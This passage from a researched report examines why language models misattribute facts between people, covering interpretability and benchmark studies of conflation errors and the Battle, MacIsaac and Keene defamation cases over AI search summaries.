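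The pushes were about twice the size of the internal state they altered, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers acknowledge that the labels are also rough, because a model can guess a detail correctly or have learned facts about a name that they didn't ask for. The bigger limitation for the Karpathy case is that "known" describes a name, not a fact. A player could count as known even if the model got his birthplace wrong, and the steering experiments don't isolate questions where the name is familiar but the answer is missing.

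A further experiment came closer to this. The researchers left out refusals and searched chat models for features that could predict a wrong answer before the model gave it. In an older Gemma model, the best feature had an AUROC of 73. Given a right and a wrong answer picked at random, its activity identified the wrong one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So there is some internal sign of a missing fact, but it is too weak to rely on.

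Not every model declines by default, either. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small Chinese model, 784 questions. It got 402 wrong and declined 147, all of them about things that happened after its training data ended. It never declined a question about an obscure older fact. When asked who won Best Actor at the 1968 Oscars, for example, it confidently named the wrong actor (Rod Steiger won).

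This model seems to answer by default. Llama 3.2 3B behaved more like Haiku, declining 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it couldn't answer correctly. Kazei suggests that the difference comes from developers' training after pretraining. If so, the circuit in Haiku reflects one developer's training, and misfires like the Karpathy one may be less relevant to models that rarely decline.

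### Why a real paper filled the gap

The experiments on Haiku and Gemma explain why a model answers when it should decline, but not why Haiku named Krizhevsky's paper. Lindsey and colleagues traced the decision to answer, but gave only a common-sense explanation for the choice of paper. They suggested that once Haiku was going to answer, it made the most plausible guess it could for someone who works on deep learning.

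The Batkin experiment supports part of this. When the researchers forced Haiku to answer, it named a seemingly random sport, so the known-answer features seem to permit an answer without supplying its content. Borrowing and inventing hardly differ for a sport, because the list of sports is short and each one has real players. Paper titles are different because models can invent them, and some invented titles have ended up as false references in published papers. Haiku could have invented one too.

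The model probably produced the AlexNet title partly because it is easy to predict. The title appears in a huge number of reference lists, so once a model has written "ImageNet Classification with", the remaining words are close to certain. Each word of an invented title would be much less predictable. Karpathy's own work may also have contributed. He was the first author of a 2014 paper called "Large-scale Video Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks", which shares five words with the AlexNet title. The model could have partly recalled this correct answer and produced the more famous, wrong title instead. This is a guess, and testing it would require a trace of the title itself.

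There is better evidence that fame matters when models match papers to people. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 papers and asked who wrote each one. If $M$ is the number of authors a model names correctly, $H$ the number of wrong names and $U$ the number of authors it leaves out, the error rate for a paper is

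$$\frac{H+U}{M+H+U}$$

Suppose a model credits the AlexNet paper to Krizhevsky, Hinton and Karpathy. Karpathy is wrong and Sutskever is missing, which makes two errors across four names, an error rate of 50%. In the experiment, error rates were above 98% for rarely cited papers and below 37% for highly cited ones. Zhong and colleagues used citations as a stand-in for how often a paper appears in training text, after checking that highly cited papers appear more often in two large public collections of such text.

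They also turned the question into multiple choice. The results indicated that the models failed on little-cited papers mainly because they had trouble recalling the authors, not because they lacked the knowledge entirely. The same could be true of Haiku. It may have had some record of Karpathy's papers that the question didn't bring up, and it could quite possibly have named the AlexNet authors if asked. However, the error rate doesn't distinguish real researchers' names from invented ones, so the experiment can't show how often a model credits a neighbor.

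Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, describe a way to tell whether a model's wrong answer depends on the name in the prompt. They had Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model complete 12,293 statements of fact. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the name and measured how much the probabilities for the next word changed. If the change was larger than the average for right answers, they classed the error as "associated", meaning that it drew on something the model had learned about that name. Their example is the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city often mentioned with him in text.

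About 16% of Llama's errors were associated. Associated errors made up 14% of its answers about the subjects with the most Wikipedia views, compared with 1% for the subjects with the fewest. We would expect this if the Karpathy error is typical, since a model must have learned something about a person before that information can lead to an error.

Associated errors were also hard to detect, because they look much like correct recall inside the model. For Llama, existing detection methods had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.69 on these errors (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.86 to 0.93 on other errors. When Cheang and colleagues trained a model to decline instead of making associated errors, it declined only 33% of the time, while the same training worked 82% of the time for other errors. Training a model to say "I don't know" may therefore be least effective against the most believable errors.

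But an associated error doesn't have to come from another person's life. Chicago is part of Obama's own life, and the mistake was calling it his birthplace. Blocking Karpathy's name in the same way would show how much Haiku's answer depended on him rather than on the request for a paper. It wouldn't show why the title was Krizhevsky's rather than another colleague's.

It isn't clear whether a model has internal features specific to swapping one person for another. *HalluSAE* (2026) reports two features that were active when a model replaced one entity with another, and two different ones that were active when it gave wrong numbers. Kazei searched 32,768 features in Qwen3-1.7B for any that indicated wrong answers in general and found only features for topics and phrasing. The two results are compatible if models have features for particular kinds of error but none for error in general.

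### One professor's life

These experiments mostly asked for a single fact. When a model writes a whole biography, the person it describes is best placed to spot the errors. In *MonperrusBench*, Martin Monperrus (2026), a professor at KTH in Stockholm who works on software, had models write about him. He sent each one the same prompt, "biography of Martin Monperrus", with randomness turned off where possible, and checked every answer by hand. He considers himself a good test case because he isn't widely known and has no known namesakes, so any borrowed detail must have come from someone with another name.

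The paper gives the number of models as 29, but its full results list 33:

| False statements in the biography | Number of models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| 1 to 2 | 6 | GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o |
| 4 to 5 | 7 | Gemini 3 Pro preview, Grok 3, GPT-3.5 |
| 7 to 9 | 6 | GPT-4, o4-mini, Grok 4 |
| 10 or more | 1 | gpt-oss-20b |

That is at least 96 false statements, or about three per model. Monperrus doesn't report how many statements each biography made, so these counts can't be converted into error rates. The longest biography, by gpt-oss-20b, had the most errors, while the shortest, by GPT-5 nano, was an eighth as long and had none. A score of zero can mean that a model had a lot of accurate information about him or that it wrote very little. Another Qwen model replied that there was no widely recognized figure by that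 name, which Monperrus accepts as true but counts as a different kind of failure.

Monperrus lists many of the errors without sorting them into borrowed and invented ones. The software tools are the easiest to classify. Models credited him with seven that he didn't write. He notes that his former students wrote one of them, RepairThemAll. GenProg, PAR and Javalanche are also real tools, built by other research groups. GenProg and PAR repair faulty programs automatically, which is Monperrus's own field, so these two errors closely resemble the Karpathy one, in which a model credited a researcher with well-known work by others in his field. A fifth name, AstOrGen, looks like a garbled version of Astor, a tool he did write. It's unclear where the other two names, Genet and Spector, came from.

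Two models credited him with GenProg, bringing the clear cases of conflation to five. Conflations were half of the errors from OpenAI's o1-mini, which credited him with both GenProg and PAR and also gave him a wrong university and a laboratory that doesn't exist. Five out of at least 96 errors is only a minimum, because most of the others can't be classified from the list. Two models gave his birth year as 1978 instead of 1981, and three wrongly listed a grant from the European Research Council, but nothing connects either error to a particular second person. Some errors are more clearly fabrications, including several of the five different names that models gave his research group. Others, such as dating his doctorate to 2007 instead of 2008, are ordinary mistakes about the right person.

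Monperrus also tested whether a model could do the checking. He gave five models his list of known false statements and asked which statements appeared in each biography. The best, Gemini 3 Pro preview, found 87.5% of them, and nearly everything it flagged was a real error. But it was matching text against an existing list, so it wouldn't catch a new false statement or identify whose life it came from.

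The ranking depends heavily on luck because each model wrote only one biography, all of the same person. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 made no errors, but GPT-5.1, released between them, made two. Gemini 2.0 Flash made none, and the newer Gemini 3 Pro preview made four. Such differences aren't good evidence of a trend. Monperrus is a computer scientist with a long public record of papers and code, and the models might do better or worse on a nurse or a local politician.

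An earlier test by Daniel M. Russell, a Google computer scientist, shows that results can differ greatly between models. ChatGPT-4 wrote a 500-word biography of him that he judged to be about half correct. Google's chatbot Bard replied that it didn't have enough information about him, although the first 26 results of a search for his name and profession were about him.

Larger studies exist, but they don't draw on the subjects' own knowledge of their lives. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) checks Gemini 2.5 Pro's biographies of 524 computer scientists against facts that other researchers had collected. *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) covers 1,527 philosophers born between 1800 and 1850. In that study, 40% of the citizenships and 90% of the influences a model gave matched neither of two reference databases. An unmatched influence might be a philosopher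 who influenced someone else, a true link missing from the databases, or some other mistake, and the comparison doesn't show which.

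## Jeffery Battle and Ashley MacIsaac: a stranger's crimes in a search summary

Monperrus suffered little when models credited him with other people's software. The same kind of error does more damage when it attributes a stranger's criminal conviction to someone, and when it appears above ordinary search results, where people read it without consulting a chatbot. This happened to Jeffery Battle on Microsoft's Bing in 2023 and to the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac on Google in 2025. Both men sued, but neither lawsuit led to a ruling on whether the company was responsible.

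### How Bing joined the two Battles

Battle, of Laurel, Maryland, is a US Air Force veteran, the head of Battle Enterprises and an adjunct professor at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University. He markets himself as "The Aerospace Professor". In May 2023, while promoting his autobiography, he discovered that Bing was presenting him as a convicted terrorist. Browning's law review article *Libel by Chatbot?* (2026) reprints the text from Battle's complaint.

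A search for "Jeffery Battle" produced a paragraph at the top of the page that began with his company, military service, teaching post and three degrees. It then read "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison", and went on to list a guilty plea to seditious conspiracy and levying war against the United States, and two extra years for refusing to testify before a grand jury.

The man sentenced to prison was Jeffrey Leon Battle, who spells his first name differently. He was one of the "Portland Seven", a group in Oregon. Some of its members tried to reach Afghanistan shortly after the September 2001 attacks to help the Taliban. Bing's paragraph linked to Jeffrey Battle's Wikipedia article.

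Very little of the paragraph was new. The first half closely follows the professor's own author biography, which appears on a site for independent authors as BookLife's *Jeffery Battle* and which Bing may have found there or elsewhere. The second half closely follows the linked article:

| In Bing's summary | In the source | Whose life |
|---|---|---|
| Head of Battle Enterprises and its subsidiary | Almost the same words | The professor's |
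| Honorably discharged Air Force veteran | Almost the same words | The professor's |
| A master's degree in aviation and two bachelor's degrees | The same degrees, with the subjects listed | The professor's |
| "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years" | "He refused to cooperate with the government and was sentenced to eighteen years" | Jeffrey Leon Battle's |
| Two years added for refusing to testify | The same words | Jeffrey Leon Battle's |

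The fourth row contains the merger. In the linked article, "He" can only mean the man in the title. The summary replaces it with "Battle", a surname that fits both men, directly after a list of the professor's degrees. "However" leads the reader to expect a contrasting fact about the same person. An honorable discharge and a guilty plea to levying war do contrast, and a human editor might have wondered whether they belonged to one man, but the summary only marks the contrast with a transition.

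The paragraph contains twelve atomic facts, seven about the professor and five about his namesake. Each has a source, so the paragraph's FActScore would be 100% if the checker had both men's pages. Its D-FActScore would be 58%, because that metric checks every fact against the one man the paragraph appears to describe.

Browning calls this "libel by juxtaposition", in which true statements about two people become defamatory because a model presents them as being about one person. He contrasts it with "libel by hallucination", in which the statement is untrue. These categories only roughly match conflation and fabrication. For example, Browning classes the case of Brian Hood as hallucination. ChatGPT said that Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison over a bribery scandal, when he was the whistleblower who had reported it. Other people had paid bribes in that scandal, so this error may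 also have been partly a conflation.

A label beneath Bing's paragraph read "This summary was generated using AI based on multiple online sources", according to the complaint quoted in the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *AI & Your Business* (2024). The model therefore merged the two men while using retrieved pages, not from its training alone. Search engines match names despite small differences in spelling because people often misspell them, and this probably brought the two men's pages together. The spelling and the middle name could still have distinguished them, but the summary preserved neither.

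### Battle's reports and his lawsuit

The following account comes from Battle's complaint, which no court has tested. He used Bing's form for reporting a concern, received a case number and exchanged emails with the Bing team. The false results disappeared at various times, then came back under different web addresses or in other places connected with his autobiography. By early June 2023 he was getting only generic acknowledgments, and the results were still appearing. On June 23 a lawyer wrote to Microsoft on his behalf and set a deadline of July 3. On July 7 Battle sued in federal court in Maryland, representing himself.

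He asked for $25 million in actual damages, plus punitive damages. He argued that he had stopped marketing his book and business because of the summary, that he risked being detained by mistake, and that his family now needed to move. According to the research project Knowing Machines, he also wanted the false information kept out of Bing "in perpetuity".

The outcome depended instead on a contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Battle v. Microsoft Corporation* (2024), Battle had held a Microsoft account since December 2003. Its terms send "any claim or controversy" about Microsoft's services, including Bing, to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a judge or jury. Battle made seven claims, including libel, negligence, assault and product liability, and the court found that the arbitration clause covered them all.

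Battle objected that Microsoft had introduced new arbitration terms after he sued. Microsoft said he had clicked to acknowledge its updated terms on October 12, 2023, three months after he filed the lawsuit. But the August 2022 version contained essentially the same clause, and Judge Lydia Kay Griggsby found no evidence of fraud. On October 23, 2024, she ordered the parties to arbitrate, put the lawsuit on hold and denied his request for an injunction as moot. She did not decide whether the paragraph was defamatory or whether Microsoft was at fault.

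Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, whose lawyers often defend libel suits, commented that the outcome might never become known. The result also depended on Battle's own account with Microsoft, which had little to do with the harm, since his complaint was about what strangers read when they searched for him. A person without an account could presumably have taken the same complaint to trial.

### A cancelled concert in Nova Scotia

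Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler from Cape Breton, Nova Scotia, has been famous in Canada since the 1990s and has won a Juno, a major Canadian music award. He was due to play on December 19, 2025, at Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax. The concert was meant to support Indigenous people in a rights dispute with the provincial government, according to Godin's *AI misinformation leads to 'mistaken identity,' concert cancellation for Cape Breton fiddler*.

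Some residents complained after seeing a Google AI Overview, an AI-generated summary, that described MacIsaac as a sex offender, and the First Nation cancelled the concert. In Mixmag's *Canadian artist's gig cancelled after AI wrongly identifies him*, MacIsaac recalls the chief's message: "We can't have you in our community due to your past criminal convictions". He had no idea what the chief was talking about.

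MacIsaac says the summary attributed several criminal convictions to him, including sexual assault and internet luring, and claimed he was on the national sex offender registry. The National Post's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026) gives the supposed term on the registry as 20 years. MacIsaac has no such convictions. He said he later learned that the claims came from online articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same surname.

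Google did not confirm this in its public statement, but its later summaries support it. When the National Post searched for that man's offences in May 2026, the result included a warning that they had been wrongly linked to the musician. The news reports describe the original summary without reproducing it, so nobody can trace the merger word by word, as is possible with Battle's. The match was probably looser than Battle's, based on a surname and perhaps a region.

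MacIsaac's reputation may have made the summary easier to believe. iNFOnews' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* reports that he ended a 1999 concert in Halifax with an obscene rant and lost many bookings because of it. His actual legal record consists of an absolute discharge, with no fine, for possessing marijuana in 2001. A reader who vaguely remembered some scandal could have assumed the summary was describing it.

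Sipekne'katik apologized in a public statement within days. It blamed "incorrect information generated through an AI-assisted search", expressed regret for the damage to MacIsaac's reputation and livelihood, and called the episode "a case of mistaken identity". It also acknowledged that the incident might have affected members of the community.

Google spokesperson Wendy Manton responded in more general terms, saying that AI Overviews change frequently to show the most "helpful" information. When the feature misinterprets web content or misses some context, she said, Google uses the example to improve its systems and may take action under its policies. Reports conflict on whether the company apologized. In an early version of the iNFOnews story, The Canadian Press (2025) reported that MacIsaac said Google had apologized. The fuller version omits this, and his lawsuit later alleged that Google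 never contacted him, apologized or published a retraction.

MacIsaac accepted the First Nation's apology but didn't reschedule the concert right away. He thought the false story had spread too widely for the correct one to reach as many people within a week, and he didn't want to bring the community bad publicity. He told The Canadian Press that he was afraid for his safety when he went on stage a few days after learning of the summary.

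### The claim against Google

In December MacIsaac said he couldn't afford a lawsuit that might take years, and invited a lawyer to take the case for free. Offers of help came from around the world. In February 2026 he filed a claim for at least 1.5 million Canadian dollars in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice.

He sought to hold Google liable for publishing the summary and for the cancellation, arguing that it was foreseeable that other people would repeat what they read. He also argued that the product was defective. According to rdnewsNOW's *Alleged defamation* (2026), the claim alleged that Google knew, or ought to have known, that AI Overviews could contain false information. He also sought punitive damages, arguing that Google would owe them if a human spokesperson had made the false accusations and should not owe less because it used software.

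Howard Winkler, a Canadian defamation lawyer not involved in the case, told the National Post that it could have a big impact. In *Crookes v. Newton* (2011), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a person who merely links to a defamatory page has not published its contents, and search engines have relied on that protection since. Winkler doubted that it would cover AI Overviews, because Google publishes its own summary in them.

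Earlier in 2026, Quebec's appeal court had ordered Google to pay a businessman $1.5 million over an ordinary link. Google had kept listing a page that falsely said he had been convicted of child molestation, even after he proved he had no such conviction. Winkler expected the ruling to have little influence outside Quebec because it depended on the province's Civil Code.

No judge decided the point in MacIsaac's case, because a notice of discontinuance filed on July 29, 2026, ended the lawsuit. The notice gave no reason. *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Ridder, 2026) reports that neither MacIsaac nor Google answered questions about it. The withdrawal is poor evidence that the claim was weak, because plaintiffs also withdraw when they settle or run out of money.

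### Why the summary was believable

An ordinary results page lists an article about a convicted man and a page about a musician under separate headlines, and the person searching has to decide whether they concern the same man. In an AI summary, that decision has already been made, and nothing in the text shows it. The residents of Sipekne'katik knew who Ashley MacIsaac was, so "mistaken identity" describes Google's error better than theirs. Sergio Ramirez's credit report at least called him a "potential match" for a name on the terrorist list, so the car salesman could judge whether Ramirez was the person listed, but the summary gave the residents no sign that there was a match to question.

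The usual advice is to check the source, and this works well against fabrication. In 2023 ChatGPT generated an accusation of sexual harassment against the law professor Jonathan Turley and cited a *Washington Post* article that did not exist. Failing to find the article would have been a strong hint that something was wrong.

A reader who checked Bing's paragraph about Battle would instead have found a working link to an article that confirmed the guilty plea and the prison sentence in almost the same words. The name in the title included a middle name and was spelled differently, but both differences were easy to overlook. The article also mentioned time in the US Army Reserve, which a reader who knew that the professor was a veteran might have taken as further confirmation.

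It isn't clear whether anyone at Sipekne'katik opened the articles behind MacIsaac's summary. A first name or photograph in them might have revealed the mistake. But the articles also reported real sexual offences under his surname, and someone already alarmed by the summary might not have read much further.

Neither case shows how many readers believed what they saw. Browning's account of Battle's complaint doesn't identify a customer, employer or official who acted on the paragraph. The evidence in MacIsaac's case is stronger because a First Nation's leaders relied on the summary when making a decision and later confirmed this publicly.

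### Who bears the harm

Residents read the summary, complained, and persuaded the First Nation to cancel before MacIsaac heard about it, so he had no chance to respond. He found out only because the chief told him the reason for the cancellation. A promoter who sees such a summary can book someone else, and the musician will never know why.

MacIsaac speculated that the same misinformation had caused a concert in Mexico to fall through earlier in 2025, but he had no proof. He also worried about what would have happened if a border officer had seen the summary while he was traveling. Battle feared being detained by mistake for similar reasons. These fears are hard to test, as are suspicions about lost bookings, so a person in this position may suffer real losses without being able to prove them in court.

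The First Nation was harmed too. It lost a concert in support of its cause and had to apologize for a decision that would have been reasonable if the summary had been true.

It is easy to forget that the mistake also affected the other man with MacIsaac's surname, who had no part in it and gained nothing from the correction. His convictions were already public, but mostly people interested in him or in local crime would have come across them. The summary showed them to anyone who looked up a famous fiddler, and the dispute then brought them international coverage. Much of that coverage left out his name, but it gave readers a reason to search for it.

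The correction also repeats the link that the original error created between the two men. In May 2026, according to the National Post, AI Overviews for searches of MacIsaac's name still mentioned the errors that Google had removed. Someone searching only for his music could learn that Google had once linked him to sex crimes, and someone who looked up the other man's offences would learn about the musician. However, the warnings are accurate, and they are probably better than silence while the false story is still circulating.

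### Do labels and corrections help?

Microsoft and Google can reply that they label AI summaries as AI-generated and correct mistakes they learn of. Both claims are partly true. Bing labeled its paragraph about Battle, and many AI Overviews end with the warning "AI responses may include mistakes". Labels can also matter in court. In 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI partly because ChatGPT had repeatedly shown a user warnings that its answers might be wrong.

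Bing's label, "Multiple online sources," sounded reassuring, though, as if several sources agreed about one man, when they were about two. Readers who followed the links, as the label encouraged, would find an article confirming the conviction. Google's warning is more candid, but it applies equally to every sentence, so readers can't tell which one to doubt. The reports do not establish whether Google's warning appeared under the MacIsaac summary. He argued that people notice the claims about a person and not the small disclaimers, and the cancellation is at least consistent with that.

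The false claims about MacIsaac seem to have been corrected much faster than those about Battle. Battle reported the error through the channel Microsoft provided, but if his complaint is accurate, he was still seeing it in early June after several removals. Deleting one result did not fix whatever had joined the two men, so the text could return when Bing assembled a new summary. The claims about MacIsaac were gone from Google's AI Overview by the time the company commented on the cancellation, apparently within days. It is hard to know how much of that speed was due to Google's improvements and how much to news coverage of a famous musician. MacIsaac said he had pursued the case partly for people without his public profile, and Battle's experience suggests that MacIsaac's concern for them was justified.

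Even the faster correction came after the concert had been cancelled. It helped people who searched later, but not those who had already read the summary or received it from a friend. A company that waits for reports will always correct an error after someone has seen it, and the first person able to report it has often already been harmed by it.

In the companies' defence, two cases don't show how often this happens. Google and Microsoft answer a huge number of searches, and no published figure gives the share of summaries that attach one person's crimes to another. But either company could have seen that the evidence was thin without knowing about these men in advance. The big US credit bureaus already require more than a name before they put a public record in someone's file. On the published facts, Bing had only a similar name with a different spelling, and Google had only a surname.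 A search company that applied anything like the bureaus' rule to criminal convictions would not have published either summary, though it would also leave out many true statements, since news articles rarely include identifiers such as a birth date.

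## James Keene and the killer he informed on

Jeffery Battle and Ashley MacIsaac each shared at least a surname with the man whose crimes a search summary attributed to them. James Keene and Larry Hall have different names, but they appear in the same story.

In 1996 Keene, from Kankakee, Illinois, received a ten-year prison sentence for a marijuana conspiracy. Seven months later the FBI offered to have his record expunged if he went undercover in the prison that held Hall, a suspected serial killer. Hall was appealing his sentence, and the FBI wanted information that would defeat the appeal. Keene befriended him, got the information and went free after 17 months. He told the story in a 2010 memoir, *In with the Devil*, which Apple TV adapted in 2022 as the series *Black Bird*.

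Keene alleges that Google's AI Overviews later described him as a murderer serving a life sentence. He has sued Google for defamation, and no court has decided whether his allegations are true.

### Whose life each statement fits

The statements below come from Keene's amended complaint of October 14, 2026. The quotations are from *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), a report by Bot Mutiny, a website that covers AI lawsuits.

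| Date | Alleged statement about Keene | Does it fit Hall? | Does it fit Keene? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Serving life without parole "for multiple convictions" | The life sentence does, but his known conviction is for kidnapping | No |
| May 2025 | Serving life for the murders of three women | The life sentence does, but he has no murder conviction | No |
| May 2025 | The name "refers to a criminal", not a celebrity | Yes, apart from the name | He had a drug conviction |
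| June 15, 2026 | Serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina | Yes | No |
| July 8, 2026 | A "successful drug/gun dealer" | No | The drugs do, but he denies selling guns |
| September 27, 2026 | A "former drug-dealing kingpin" | No | The drugs do, but he denies being a kingpin |
| September 28, 2026 | Ten years in 1996 for a "marijuana and weapons conspiracy" | No | The sentence and the marijuana do, but he denies any weapons charge |

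The mention of Butner is the best evidence that Google's system confused the two men. Hall is in the federal prison complex there, but Keene met him at a federal prison hospital in Springfield, Missouri, so Butner wasn't part of their time together. The United States has more than a hundred federal prisons, and it would be quite a coincidence if the system had invented a prison that matched Hall's and also given Hall's sentence. Butner is a more likely invention than most, though, because it is famous as the place where the fraudster Bernie Madoff died.

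The words "without parole" are weaker evidence because they would apply to either man's sentence. Congress abolished parole for federal crimes committed after November 1987.

The claim about three murdered women is also false of Hall. Investigators count two confirmed victims and suspect dozens more, but no court has convicted him of murder. If the claim did come from Hall's life, Google's system got his record wrong as well as attributing it to Keene. Checking each fact against both men's pages would have caught this error, though not the one in Bing's paragraph about Battle.

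The statements about guns and a drug "kingpin" have no apparent connection to Hall and look like exaggerations of Keene's own record. If Keene is right that he never sold guns or faced a weapons charge, the gun claims either were fabricated or came from some third person.

*Parties Brief Court On AI Overview Murder Defamation Case Issues* (2025), an earlier legal news report from Mealey's, describes something closer to a full composite. According to its summary of the claim, AI Overviews described Keene as once convicted of a drug crime and now serving life for multiple murders. That description combines Keene's own drug conviction with Hall's life sentence.

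A model could confuse the two men because even a short account of Keene's life has to mention two prisoners and their sentences. A line such as "The FBI sent Keene to befriend Hall, and he is still serving life" is clear to someone who knows the story, but a model could take "he" to mean Keene. One of the May 2025 overviews cited Wikipedia for the life sentence. Keene says the Wikipedia article mentioned no such sentence, though an article about Hall would have.

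All this is an inference from how well the details match. Nobody has published a record of the pages Google's system used, and the quotations depend on Keene's complaint and the screenshots attached to it. Keene alleges that Google privately apologized for an "unknown error" by its AI, which isn't evidence that the AI confused him with Hall. Reason's *Large Libel Models*, a collection of posts about AI defamation cases, describes the accusations as hallucinated, a word that covers both conflation and fabrication.

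By June 2026, there was a second possible source for the error. News reports about the lawsuit had been putting Keene's name next to the words "life sentence" for months, and a summary could have drawn on them. Those reports would explain the life sentence better than they would explain Butner.

### From Cook County to federal court

Keene first sued in the Circuit Court of Cook County, which covers Chicago. On or about September 22, 2025, the case moved to the federal court for the Northern District of Illinois through removal, which US law allows defendants to use in certain cases. Google then asked Judge Thomas M. Durkin to dismiss it. In November the two sides told him that any trial would take about a week.

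In September 2026 Durkin let part of the case proceed. A motion to dismiss tests whether the allegations would support a legal claim if true, so Durkin did not find that Google had defamed anyone. According to the amended complaint, he dismissed one of the original exhibits, and Keene has dropped the allegations tied to it. In July the Delaware judge Adams had also refused to dismiss a lawsuit over Google's AI, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). But the activist Robby Starbuck alleges that the AI made up accusations from nothing, and Delaware courts require only that a claim be possible, a lower bar than the federal test of plausibility.

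Keene's amended complaint makes a single claim, defamation per se. This category covers accusations so damaging, such as accusations of serious crimes, that the plaintiff doesn't have to prove a specific loss like MacIsaac's cancelled concert. Keene must still show that other people saw the statements, and he names several who he says got the same or similar results.

The amount he wants is unclear. He asks for at least $2,500,000 on the first page, but for "$250.000.000" in the request at the end, with periods instead of commas. If that means $250 million, it is 100 times as much. As of October 15, Google had not responded to the amended complaint.

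Section 230, a familiar defense for internet companies, probably won't help Google much. The 1996 federal law protects online services from liability for what other people post. *Can AI Libel You?*, a discussion between law professors Volokh and Bambauer, argues that the law doesn't protect text an AI generates. Google would have a better case for immunity if an overview had reproduced a false sentence from Wikipedia, but Keene alleges that Wikipedia had no such sentence.

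### Can a summary with a warning still state a fact?

In a brief of January 12, 2026, Google argued that AI Overviews are starting points for research and come with a warning that AI "may include mistakes". It concluded that ordinary users would not believe an overview conveyed facts, as Mealey's reported in *Google* (2026).

This argument is stronger than it may sound, because defamation in US law depends on how a reasonable reader would understand the words in context. That is why nobody wins damages over an obvious parody. A search user knows that a program wrote the overview, is warned that it may be wrong, and can open the links to check. If courts ignored the warning, Google might owe damages for errors in text it had described as unreliable, and it might respond by withdrawing summaries that many people find useful.

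Google can also point to how people use the feature. Its May 2024 post *AI Overviews* describes users treating the summaries as a "jumping off point" for visiting websites. But the same post states that people trust Google Search "to provide accurate information", which Keene could quote to argue that readers take the summaries as factual.

The argument is also hard to apply to the statement about Butner, which gives a prison term and a town and is hard to read as anything except a claim of fact. A warning lowers a reader's confidence in the claim without changing what it means. One post in the Reason collection argues that a statement can be defamatory even if readers realize there is a considerable risk of error. A newspaper that prints a false accusation usually can't escape liability by calling it a rumor, because some readers will believe it and others will at least wonder whether it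 is true.

The best precedent for Google is *Walters v. OpenAI*, the 2025 Georgia ruling that turned partly on ChatGPT's warnings. The court held that ChatGPT's false account of a lawsuit did not convey facts in the circumstances. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, an alert by a law firm, the court relied on four circumstances:

- ChatGPT warned the journalist using it that it couldn't open the document he had asked about.
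- OpenAI's terms of use stated that answers might be inaccurate.
- The journalist had a copy of the real document.
- He quickly recognized the answer as fabricated.

Someone who looks up Keene after watching *Black Bird*, by contrast, probably has no court record to hand and no reason to doubt a summary that places him in prison, since the series is about his time there. An overview that wrongly cites Wikipedia also gives readers who don't click the link a reason to trust it. Google could reply that its links do the same job as the journalist's copy, which would be persuasive if they appeared beside the false claim and clearly contradicted it.

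None of this matters unless Google can show that users saw a warning. Durkin treated this as a disputed fact, and the feature's history suggests why it could be hard to settle. *Google AI Overviews Tests Check Important Info Disclaimer* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2025) reported that Google was testing a notice with the words "Check important info" in April 2025, the month before the first statements. The site's writer couldn't get the notice to appear for himself. *Google AI Overviews Notice* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2025) reported that by November Google was testing a much larger notice, which advised users to check information in multiple places.

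So two people who searched for Keene on the same day in 2025 may have seen different warnings, or one may have seen none. Someone who saw the Butner statement a year later may have seen yet another version. Gregory reports in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that a *Guardian* investigation criticized how Google presented its warnings on medical answers. The investigation doesn't establish what appeared under Keene's name, but it is a reason to look at the actual screens before giving the warning much weight.

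### Actual malice when nobody wrote the sentence

Even if the overviews stated false facts, Keene has to prove that Google knew they were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. This is called "actual malice", though it doesn't require spite. Durkin treated him as a limited public figure, meaning someone prominent in connection with a particular subject, and such people must prove actual malice under the US Supreme Court's 1964 decision in *New York Times v. Sullivan* and later cases. The evidence must be "clear and convincing", a higher standard than in most civil cases. A private person suing over the same words can often win by showing carelessness.

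With a newspaper, a court can ask what the reporter and editor knew before they published. Presumably nobody at Google read the sentence about Butner before it appeared. Neither the program that produced it nor the company as an abstract entity has a state of mind in the sense the rule requires. As Adams explains, a plaintiff suing an institution must prove that the people in it who were responsible for the publication acted with actual malice.

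This is probably Google's strongest argument. Its engineers know that some AI Overviews contain errors, but that doesn't mean they knew this one did. Courts don't call newspaper editors reckless for printing a paper they know will contain a few mistakes. In *Walters*, the plaintiff had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the particular answer would probably be false. Google can also argue that warning readers about errors shows some concern for the truth.

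The difficulty with this argument is that if only knowledge of the exact sentence counts, a company that publishes without human review could hardly ever have actual malice when a falsehood first appears. Automating the work would then give the company more protection than a newspaper with careful editors, which can lose because a reporter had serious doubts about a story.

Keene could instead try to show that the system was designed recklessly. For instance, he might find evidence that the people in charge knew it often attributed one person's crimes to another and released it without a check. That would be more specific than a general awareness of mistakes, but he would still need to connect it to people who seriously doubted summaries like the one about him. The published allegations don't make that connection.

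### What Keene's complaints to Google change

Keene's main argument avoids much of this problem. He says that he complained on May 27, 2025, again four days later, and again after June 27, and that the company failed to take reasonable steps over seventeen months. Anyone at Google who read an accurate complaint could have known that the life sentence was false. Adams notes that courts have accepted a refusal to retract a false statement, or to acknowledge a known error, as evidence of actual malice.

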